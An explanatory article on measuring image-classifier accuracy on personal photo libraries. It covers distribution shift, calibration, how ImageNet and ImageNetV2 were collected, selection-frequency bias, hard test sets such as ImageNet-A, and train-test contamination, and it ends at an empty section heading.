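# Testing image classifiers on private, uncurated photo collections

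## Classifiers, benchmarks and distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a list of classes, such as "tabby cat", "teapot" or "power drill". Most published accuracy figures come from public benchmarks, collections of labelled photographs that any research group can use to test its models. Personal photographs differ from benchmark photographs in lighting, framing and subject, so a classifier's accuracy on them can differ from its benchmark accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires labels, which personal photographs usually lack, and estimating it without labels requires assumptions about how the two kinds of photograph differ.

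### From scores to an answer

A modern classifier is a neural network that computes one number, a score or "logit", for each class in its label space (the list of classes from which an answer may come). A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If a classifier with only three classes scores a photograph 3 for "tabby cat", 1 for "Egyptian cat" and 0 for "pillow", the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, "tabby cat", and its confidence is that probability, 0.844. The probabilities add up to one whatever the photograph shows, so given a picture of a bicycle, this classifier would still split the full probability among these three classes.

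A confidence of 0.844 is reliable only to the extent that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, which requires this match at every confidence level. For example, of 100 answers that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, testers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an error of zero.

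Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older neural networks with newer ones and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, the main benchmark. For some years the accepted view had been that neural networks in general are overconfident, after Guo and colleagues found this in the accurate, deep networks of their day. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). The calibration ranking changed on less familiar photographs, which tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy. This made the older networks' overconfidence worse and cancelled part of the newer networks' underconfidence.

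Calibration depends on both the classifier and the collection. If a classifier were calibrated on someone's photo library, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so a tester could measure that accuracy without labelling any photos. But good calibration on a benchmark does not establish good calibration on the library.

### ImageNet-1k and the meaning of a held-out score

Most of the figures in this field come from the ImageNet-1k benchmark, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, and 1,281,167 training images. The validation set has another 50,000 images, 50 per class. The test set has 100,000 more, but the organisers withheld their labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set. The photographs came from Flickr and image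 search engines, and paid workers confirmed that each one showed its class.

Each image carries one label, although it may show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A classifier cannot tell from the picture which of the two it should name, so their competition accepted up to five answers per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the first five answers, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first answer is correct. The two can differ widely. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web, scored 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Recent work mostly reports top-1 accuracy.

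Validation images are "held out", meaning that the classifier did not train on them, so its score on them can be used to forecast its accuracy on future images. The forecast assumes that the held-out images and the future images are independent draws from the same process, which statisticians abbreviate as IID (independent and identically distributed). When this assumption holds, the forecast is very accurate. For a classifier that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of a score on 50,000 images is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

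That precision accounts only for sampling error, so it applies only to further images that the same search engines would have returned for the same queries and that the same workers would have approved. People don't build family photo libraries that way. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the held-out score is no longer a valid estimate once the two processes differ. A larger validation set from the old process doesn't fix this.

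### How a photo library can differ from a benchmark

A distribution shift is any difference between the processes that produced the labelled source data and the target collection. If x is an image and y is its correct label, their joint probability factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the common kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the relationship between image and label, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dim indoor light causes a similar shift in home photos. For example, a photo of a teapot in a dark kitchen is darker and grainier than most teapot photos on the web. Framing can also cause failures. Phones hold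 many close-ups in which a face fills the frame, and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a face detector that worked well on all benchmarks but failed on such close-ups because the training set had none.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images each of power drills and of every dog breed it includes, whereas a family with a dog may own thousands of pictures of it and one of a drill. Label shift can raise or lower overall accuracy. If a classifier gets 95% of pet photographs and 60% of drill photographs right, it scores 77.5% on an even mixture and 94.3% on a library with 98 pets for every 2 drills, although its accuracy on each class is the same. If the family's dog belongs to a breed that the classifier confuses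 with another, the many photographs of that dog lower the overall score.

Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, p(y|x). The textbook's example is American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on where it is. In a household photograph, the residents may call a straw mat a bed because somebody sleeps on it, while an annotator elsewhere may call it a mat. This could also reasonably be called covariate shift, if "bed" has always meant a thing to sleep on and the source data merely lacked mats. Nobody can tell which it is from the pixels, and someone has to decide what the label covers before anyone can score the answer.

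Real libraries mix all of these shifts. Even the dog example is not pure label shift, since the thousands of pictures show one animal on one sofa rather than the variety of animals that the benchmark has for its breed. The distinctions still matter because the corrections differ. Under pure covariate shift, one can reweight the labelled source images, giving more weight to those that resemble the target collection, provided that the source data contain some images of each sort found there. Under pure label shift, one reweights the classes instead. Arbitrary concept shift cannot be corrected without new labels. The textbook gives the example of a world in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight, which makes every previously correct answer wrong even though the images have not changed.

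### Unknown objects and altered images

Out-of-distribution detection is one of two problems that are easily confused with accuracy on known classes under shift. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines it as the rejection of images that contain no object from any of the known classes. For ImageNet-1k, a close-up of a grandmother's face will usually be such an image. The classifier should abstain, but its softmax has no entry for "none of these", and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that classifiers often give very confident answers in such cases. This problem arises constantly in photo libraries. A classifier that is excellent at naming badly lit teapots can still be hopeless at abstaining on faces, so a single accuracy figure for both abilities would not describe either one.

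Even for specialists, it takes work to keep known classes out of a test set meant to contain only unknown ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly used as "unknown" for ImageNet-1k. In three of the collections, more than half of the images contained a known class. Tests using these images penalised classifiers for correctly recognising those objects.

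Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Garg and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in their title to refer to ordinary accuracy after a shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" for any change in the distribution of labels and ties it closely to the arrival of unseen classes, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses a new class as an example of "label shift". The term "label shift" is clearer when reserved for changes in the proportions of the classifier's existing classes.

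The other related problem is resistance to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier fail. This is a security problem, whereas faults such as poor light or a thumb over the lens are accidental. Robustness to one kind of fault is no evidence of robustness to the other. The name ImageNet Adversarial, which is also used for the test set ImageNet-A, can also mislead, because the set consists of unaltered photographs. Hekler and colleagues rightly treat it as a real-world distribution shift.

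### Private and uncurated

A personal photo library differs from a benchmark in being both private and uncurated. A collection is private if nobody has published it, so no one could have gathered it into training data. It is uncurated if nobody has filtered it for clarity, typicality, a known class or difficulty. The two properties are independent, and all four combinations occur.

| | Curated | Uncurated, or barely curated |
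|---|---|---|
| **Public** | The ImageNet-1k validation set | Public Instagram posts, gathered in bulk |
| **Private** | Forty prints chosen for a wedding album | A phone's whole camera roll, with its blurred shots and receipts |

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a real example of the Instagram case. The researchers started with about 17 billion images from public posts, which had been screened for little besides harmful content by the platform's moderation. They then selected 1,689 million images for balanced coverage of visual concepts, which moved the data from the right-hand column of the table to the left but kept it in the top row. "Barely curated" is the fair description of the original pool, since people choose what to post and seldom post blurred shots.

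If a classifier does worse on a camera roll than on ImageNet, there are at least two possible explanations. ImageNet's photographs may be easier because people selected them, or the classifier may have been trained on them (contamination). A camera roll differs from ImageNet in both respects, so comparing the two cannot separate these explanations. The wedding album and the Instagram pool each differ in only one respect, so they can help separate them. Labels can also be private when the photographs are public. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of the public ImageNet validation images and tested models before releasing the new labels.

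### The kinds of model

Four kinds of model can act as classifiers. They differ in their training data and in how one gets a label from them. Kisel and colleagues tested all four on those 31,250 images and measured the accuracies below against the original ImageNet labels.

Supervised classifiers learn from labeled images and have a fixed list of classes, with one output for each. Those trained on ImageNet's own labels do best on ImageNet. EVA-02, the strongest in the comparison, reached 90.1%. Using a classifier on a class outside its list requires further training.

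Image-text models learn from images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, one writes a phrase such as "A photo of a teapot" for each class, measures the similarity between each phrase's embedding and the photograph's, and passes the scaled similarities through a softmax. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its labelled training images, which is called zero-shot classification. The label space is a list of phrases that anyone can edit, which suits a photo library, but the wording affects accuracy. The class name "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, for example, and averaging over 80 phrasings raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.5 points over a single one.

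CLIP's successors use the same approach with more data and better training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on a dataset of 10 billion images, with an objective that treats every pairing of an image with a text as a separate yes-or-no question. The largest model scored 84.1% in the comparison. Meta's Perception Encoder was trained first on image-text pairs and then on captioned videos. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 86.6% across ImageNet's validation set and five variants meant to be harder or different.

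Self-supervised encoders learn from images alone. DINOv3 trained largely on the Instagram selection, by matching its representations of different crops of an image and by filling in hidden patches. This training doesn't teach the encoder class names, so it needs a classifier on top. The classifier can be a single layer trained on labelled images, or a vote among the labelled images with the nearest embeddings. DINOv3 scored 84.2% with a vote among 11 neighbours from ImageNet's training set. Its own training had also included ImageNet images, without their labels.

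Multimodal language models are chatbots that accept pictures. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of embeddings and a language model uses them to write a reply. The reply is free text, so the tester has to match it to a class. The tester can offer a few options, supply all 1,000 class names, or let the model describe the image freely and take the class name closest in meaning. GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the full list of names and 70.9% with free description. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so these figures are better evidence of the test method's effect than of what current models can do. The reply also comes without a ready probability for each class, so any method that relies on confidence must get one another way.

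## How photographs are selected for a test set

A camera roll differs from ImageNet in two ways, privacy and curation. Curation is easier to study because a research group can gather photographs of the same classes from the same website and vary only the rule for choosing among them. In the best-known experiment of this kind, changing the rule moved average top-1 accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Most of the work dates from 2019 to 2023 and its models are no longer current, but its findings about selection don't depend on using the latest models.

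### ImageNet's collection process

ImageNet's organisers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, and entered the synonyms into image search engines. When a class needed more pictures, they added a word from its parent class to the query or translated the query into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. The training images came from several search engines, while almost all the validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and ticked those that showed the class. The organisers included an image if enough workers ticked it, with a threshold that varied by class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, reconstructed this process to repeat it. They put the workforce at over 49,000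 people in 167 countries and expected only about one candidate in ten to be good enough.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the pipeline asked workers only to validate one proposed label, which is easier than classifying the image. Workers who have just read the definition of "throne" will all tick a gilded chair in an empty hall, but only some will tick a chair half hidden behind a person, so thatQphotograph may fall below the threshold. The instructions told workers to ignore clutter and obstructions, but most of them still had to recognize the object for a picture to be accepted. Clear and typical pictures therefore had an advantage, even though nobody had set out to collect easy ones.

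Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to measure that advantage by removing the human check. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and selected images by caption alone, without anyone looking at the pictures. Each caption had to contain the name of an ImageNet class and be close in meaning to that class's definition. This gave them 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet's own. Images of the same class also resembled each other less than in ImageNet, and the models did worst in the classes with the most variety.

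Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that a caption carries much less information than a picture. Somebody who sees the pictures can favour teapots in profile on a white background, and probably will without noticing, but somebody who picks by the caption "my grandmother's teapot" cannot, because the caption doesn't mention the angle or the background. To check this, Shirali and Hardt took the original captions that other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images and looked up the most similar captions in LAION. The pictures with those captions were still more varied than ImageNet's, so the captions alone cannot account for ImageNet's uniformity.

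Some captions may be wrong, so label errors could account for part of the loss in accuracy. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two collections, which suggests that the labels are mostly sound. But CLIP is not an independent check, because LAION's makers had used it to discard images that did not fit their captions, and Shirali and Hardt used its text encoder to pick the captions. The direction of the effect is credible, but its exact size is less certain.

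### The ImageNetV2 replication

Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the human check exactly. They wanted to know whether classifiers would do as well on new photographs, gathered in the same way, as on the validation set the field had used for years.

To build a new ImageNet test set, Recht et al. (2019) searched Flickr using WordNet synonyms for each class. They limited the search to photographs taken and uploaded in the year from July 11, 2012, the day after ImageNet's last public release, but extended this to two years for some classes. Searching ImageNet's own period would have matched the original more closely, but ImageNet might already have taken the good pictures from that period, and near-copies of old test images could have ended up in the new set. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might itself rely on a model trained on ImageNet, and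 so favour pictures that such models classify easily. The searches returned 208,145 candidates.

At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged each candidate, in grids of 48 with instructions modelled on the original ones. This gave every photograph a selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked it when shown it under its class name. Selection frequency depends on the class as well as the picture. African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, whereas nails scored low because workers confused the fastener with fingernails. Every grid also contained some photographs from the old validation set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new photographs with the same workers.

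The researchers drew three test sets from this pool, each with 10,000 images, ten per class, and reviewed them by eye to remove wrong labels and near-duplicates. The sets differ only in the rule used to select images.

| Test set | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the old validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the old images of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
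| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"ImageNetV2" usually refers to the MatchedFrequency set. The models tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original images. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the 2012 network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When the new set included only the easiest candidates, accuracy was slightly higher than on the original images.

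The top and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, even though both sets used the same classes, website and workers, and the team checked the labels by hand. Almost all the convolutional networks published since AlexNet fall within a range of about that width, so the rule for picking photographs mattered as much as six years of progress in the models. Recht and colleagues note that they could have assembled a set even harder than MatchedFrequency from correctly labelled Flickr photographs that, on average, more than half of the workers had ticked.

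The MatchedFrequency row of the table is puzzling. Its new photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old validation images with the same workers. By this measure, the new photographs were, if anything, slightly easier.

### Was it overfitting to the old test set?

Many researchers would have expected the explanation to be that models had adapted to the validation images, because for years people had compared design choices by their scores on those images and kept whatever scored best. This can adapt models to a test set even if they never train on it, and their scores then overstate their accuracy on other images.

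Recht and colleagues separated this possibility from others by splitting the difference between old and new accuracy. Let S be the old test set and D the process that produced it, let S′ and D′ be the new ones, and let A be a model's accuracy on each. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning has inflated the old score. The second is the distribution gap, a real difference between the two collection processes. The third is random variation in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, this is about one percentage point either way, which is far too small to matter here.

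Comparing a series of models can separate the effects of adaptivity and distribution, whereas a single model shows only their sum. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models, which come after more rounds of tuning, should have the most inflated scores, and gains on the old images should be smaller on the new ones. Instead, each additional point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new set (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

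A further experiment also suggests that years of tuning don't explain the high scores on ImageNet's validation set. The team took 50,000 images out of the training set, put the validation images in their place, and trained a ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, from scratch. They did this five times, holding out different images each time. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was about 92.6% each time, almost the same as the 92.5% on the official validation set, while on ImageNetV2 it was 84.7%. If tuning had raised the validation scores, accuracy on the held-out images should have been lower. The experiment doesn't fully rule out tuning, since people also choose designs partly by how well they fit the training images.

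Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, in which case no trend would show. That would be a strange coincidence, because the field had spent far longer tuning the models of 2018 than it had spent on AlexNet. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder but couldn't say why.

### How noise makes matched photographs harder

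Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason in the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would tick a photograph, and errors in this estimate do not cancel out when photographs from two different pools are matched. They illustrate this with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but ten more flips would show that they are still fair.

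The same thing happens with photographs, as a made-up example shows. Suppose every photograph is either clear or murky. A worker ticks a clear photograph with probability 0.9 and a murky one with probability 0.5, and a classifier gets 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the murky ones right. ImageNet's photographs have already been filtered, so 80% of them are clear, compared with only 20% of the fresh candidates from Flickr.

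Now consider the photographs that exactly seven workers out of ten ticked. The probability of this result is 120 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.057 for a clear photograph and 120 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.117 for a murky one. By Bayes' rule, the share of clear photographs among those with seven ticks is

- in ImageNet: (0.8 × 0.057) / (0.8 × 0.057 + 0.2 × 0.117) = 66%
- among the candidates: (0.2 × 0.057) / (0.2 × 0.057 + 0.8 × 0.117) = 11%

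A tester who replaces an ImageNet photograph that scored 0.7 with a candidate that scored 0.7 is mostly swapping clear pictures for murky ones that scored that high by chance. If the tester repeats this for every possible score, keeping ImageNet's proportions, the new test set is 65% clear pictures instead of 80%. The recorded selection frequency averages 0.82 in both sets. If new workers judged the same photographs, the average would be 0.82 for the old set and 0.76 for the new one. The classifier's accuracy would be 84% on the old set and 79.6% on the new one, a drop of 4.4 points with no overfitting.

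Using more workers per image reduces the bias but never removes it entirely. Engstrom and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the true frequencies in the two pools follow beta distributions, with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n / (n + α + β) has ImageNet's frequencies and the rest has Flickr's. If α and β are both 2, the ImageNet share is 71% with ten workers and 96% with a hundred.

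To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, in grids that mixed old and new images. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Both figures rose, probably because the new study's workers were better paid and were screened. The difference between the sets is more trustworthy than the figures themselves, because the workers could not tell which set an image came from. ImageNetV2 had scored slightly higher than the old images in the first study, but it scored lower in the new one. The original data also fit the explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with only five of the ten original workers, which makes the frequencies noisier, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

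They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its true selection frequencies were the same as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the frequencies from 40 workers cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. These frequencies are still a little noisy, so the team applied the jackknife, a standard technique that estimates bias from how a result changes when one observation is left out. This reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the unobserved true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. This last figure, the one people quote, depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, though the jackknife gives a fairly close figure under quite different assumptions.

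Even the 3.6 points may not be a failure to generalise. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that bias still accounts for some of them, because their model ignores that some workers tick photographs more readily than others. They also point out that two groups of workers, several years apart, have approved the old photographs, while only one group has approved the new ones. If the two groups understood the classes a little differently, the old photographs would be clearer examples of their classes.

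After the correction, Recht and colleagues' results no longer clearly show that later models lose less accuracy on the new test set. Each point gained on the old set goes with a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Overfitting would make gains smaller on new photographs, but there is still no sign of that.

The classifiers' accuracy was about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, even though the corrected loss is only 3.6 points. The correction shows that most of the drop comes from photographs that fewer people would tick. This should worry anyone interested in a photo library, because a library has had no such filter and may well contain more murky photographs than ImageNetV2.

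### People on the same photographs

The less popular photographs may be harder for anyone to recognise. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five people, all co-authors. Three of them first reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, 182,597 answers in all, and decided which were correct. An image could have several correct answers, so nobody lost a point for saying "desk" when the official label was "laptop". All five then trained for about two months on other ImageNet photographs, including a good deal of practice on dog breeds. For the test they labelled 2,000 new photographs, half from each set, in shuffled order. They could consult 100 training images of each class and a guide they had written, and they took a median of 26 seconds per photograph.

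The largest drop in accuracy for any of the five people was 0.9 points, and one person scored half a point higher on the new photographs. The models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points under the same scoring. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the most accurate model, which was trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

With 1,000 photographs from each set, each person's score is uncertain by one to two points, so a measured drop of 0.9 points could really be zero or two. But because all five people's results agree, a drop as large as the models' is very unlikely for people with this training. Three of the five had seen the test photographs while reviewing the models' answers and may have remembered some, although they stayed away from the data for six months afterwards. The other two had never seen the photographs, and their drops were similar, at 0.9 and 0.7 points.

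A photograph with a low selection frequency can still be recognisable. Crowd workers selected the new photographs less often than the old ones, but trained people with enough time recognised both equally well. The new photographs therefore contain the information needed for a correct answer, but the models of 2020 did not use it.

An older and more famous comparison could not have shown what happens when the photographs change, because all its images came from ImageNet's own test set. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated human top-5 error on ImageNet at 5.1%, and by early 2015 people were claiming that machines had surpassed human accuracy. The 5.1% was the error of one expert who labelled 1,500 images. A second expert, who labelled far fewer, had an error of 12.0%.

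*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study of 315 models, disputes how much of the models' drop in accuracy is real. It attributes much of the drop to photographs that show several things. By its count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, against 16% in the old validation set. The models lost 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 when scored against the single official label. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one.

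This is hard to reconcile with the gap of 5 to 8 points that remained when Shankar and colleagues accepted several labels. Some of the 315 models are newer and may be better, but the difference may also come from the labels. Anzaku and colleagues took the valid labels for the two sets from two separate annotation projects. If the annotators for ImageNetV2 accepted labels more readily, they would have found more photographs with several labels, and more of the models' answers there would have counted as correct. Anzaku and colleagues themselves mention that Shankar and colleagues found much closer shares of such photographs, 30.0% and 34.4%, in samples of 1,000 images per set. Until one group of annotators labels both sets in full by the same rules, the estimate of 5 to 8 points looks safer for the models of that time.

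### Collecting failures and collecting oddities

Unlike ImageNetV2, which was meant to be ordinary, some test sets are hard on purpose. One way to make them hard is adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the photographs that some existing model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A this way. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier should be able to tell apart, such as Persian cat and candle, and downloaded photographs of them from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The team discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep one type of mistake from dominating, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for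 lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they selected 7,500 clear photographs by hand, each showing a single class.

The team downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, for example. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of them, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, from which the team selected only 80.

These photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, so its score on them is uninformative. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and had no part in the filtering, got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes. The team estimated that people get roughly 90% of ImageNet-A right. If DenseNet-121's mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, it should have done about as well as usual, so the networks of the time shared weaknesses. The team could describe some of them. Classifiers associated wood with nails and feeders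 with hummingbirds, and they labeled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) objected that such a set measures the worst case and makes models look worse than they are. He collected odd pictures without using a model to select them. D2O has 8,060 images in 36 categories, 29 of which are also in ImageNet. Many came from Flickr and Google searches for particular countries, materials or periods, or for phrases like "odd helmet". Others are drawings, clip art or the output of image generators such as DALL-E 2. Three annotators confirmed every label.

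The best model Borji compared, a network trained to predict hashtags on social media images, scored about 60% on D2O and 85.4% on ImageNet. Ten models averaged around 30% on D2O, but the same ten averaged only about 5% on ImageNet-A's photographs of the 11 categories the two datasets share. Clutter in the ImageNet-A photographs explains part of that difference. When Borji cropped them to the object being classified, the models did considerably better, even though the crops had low resolution.

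Average performance on D2O describes only the kind of images that one collector found when he was looking for odd things, although Borji presents the dataset as a guide to average-case performance because it mixes easy and hard images. His "person" category includes figures made of wire, clay and matches. Commercial and open-source face detectors found the face in only 23% to 51% of his face pictures, but this doesn't show that they would miss half of the faces in a family album.

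ImageNet-A has the same problem in a more extreme form. Overall accuracy on a photo library depends on the mix of photographs in it. A collection of hard photographs, however large, can be used to measure a classifier's accuracy on such photographs, but not how common they are in the library. Suppose that a classifier gets 60% of hard photographs right and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88.5% if 5% of the library's photographs are hard, and 81% if 30% are.

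Even accuracy is hard to carry over from an adversarially filtered test set, because one network's mistakes determine which photographs it contains. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonflies because a ResNet-50 had recognised them or come close, and a score on the final 80 doesn't account for those discarded photographs. Test sets such as ObjectNet, VizWiz-Classification and Dollar Street, which get their photographs from people's homes and from blind photographers, are closer to a photo library in this respect, because nobody chose the pictures for being misclassified.

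## Whether the model has already seen the photographs

Even a test set that nobody filtered for difficulty can give misleading results if the classifier was trained on its photographs. Most test sets are public, and developers now train classifiers on billions of images from the public web, so a high score on a public test may come partly from having memorized particular photographs. A private library avoids this problem because its photographs are not in the training data.

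A test can still be informative if the classifier has trained on similar photographs. If it names a teapot correctly because it trained on thousands of other kitchen photographs, it will probably recognise a teapot in a private photograph too. But if it succeeds because it trained on a copy of the same picture, its success is no evidence that it can name a teapot in somebody's kitchen.

### Copies, near-copies, labels and style

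*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) distinguishes hard leakage, in which the training data contain a test image itself, from soft leakage, in which they contain a nearly identical one, such as a crop or another shot of the same object. It also separates image-only leakage, in which the classifier trained on the picture without its label, from full leakage, in which it trained on both. The second distinction is less clear for models such as CLIP that learn from captions. A web copy of a test image often has a caption that names the object, so the training data can contain the answer without the official label.

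Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) describe a broader problem that they call domain contamination. The training data contain many images in the same style as the test images, though not necessarily copies of them. For example, researchers use test sets of sketches to find out whether a classifier that learned from photographs can cope with drawings. The test cannot answer that question if the classifier also trained on millions of drawings.

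### Counting copies

To find copies, Ramos and colleagues turned every image into an embedding with CLIP's image encoder and looked up the most similar training image for each test image. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 for an exact match. They counted a pair as identical at 0.98 or above and as nearly identical from 0.95 to 0.98. In a trial with 5,000 Flickr photographs, the 0.95 threshold caught every unaltered copy, but only 16% of copies that the team had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed. It raised almost no false alarms, but the trial searched only 31,783 photographs. LAION-400M is about 13,000 times larger, so it has far more chances to contain an unrelated lookalike.

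By this method, LAION-400M contains copies or near-copies of 4.6% of ImageNet's evaluation images and 10.7% of those in Open Images, another collection of Flickr photographs. An open version of CLIP trained on LAION scored 67.7% on the 2,281 ImageNet validation images with a copy or near-copy, and 53.5% on the rest. Because so few images are affected, leaving them out lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

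The 14-point difference may not come from recall. Pictures with several similar versions on the web probably include many product shots and other clear views, which any classifier would find easier. Accuracy was also lower, at 60.2%, on the 271 images with an identical copy, where recall should help most.

Recall is easier to see when the labels have leaked too. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 of ImageNet's validation images have an identical copy in its training set, and that 778 of these copies have a different label. ResNet-50 gave the official validation answer for all 11 images with matching labels, but for only 29% of the other 778. Many of these 778 pictures probably show two objects or fit two overlapping classes, so they would be hard for a classifier that had not been trained on them. But such a classifier could get about half of them right by guessing between the two labels,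 so 29% suggests that ResNet-50 had learned the training label. In this case contamination lowered the score, since removing the 789 images raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%.

Contamination also affects the training data of multimodal language models. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) compares the 17 million images in FineVision, an open training collection, with the images of 66 public benchmarks. An encoder designed to detect copies, again with a threshold of 0.95, flagged 1.02% of FineVision's images and 2.15% to 3.05% of the images in three older collections. These are shares of the training images, so they are not comparable with the shares of test images that Ramos and colleagues report.

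Wiedmann and colleagues then removed the flagged images and retrained a small model on each collection. Its average score on 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. Many of these benchmarks consist of questions about charts and documents, and the training collections often pair an image with questions and answers about it. A copied image may therefore reveal more about the answers than it would in a test that only requires naming an object. The flagged images may also have helped the model in ways other than recall. The team released FineVision with the flagged images still in it because a match does not prove contamination.

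### Matches that are not copies

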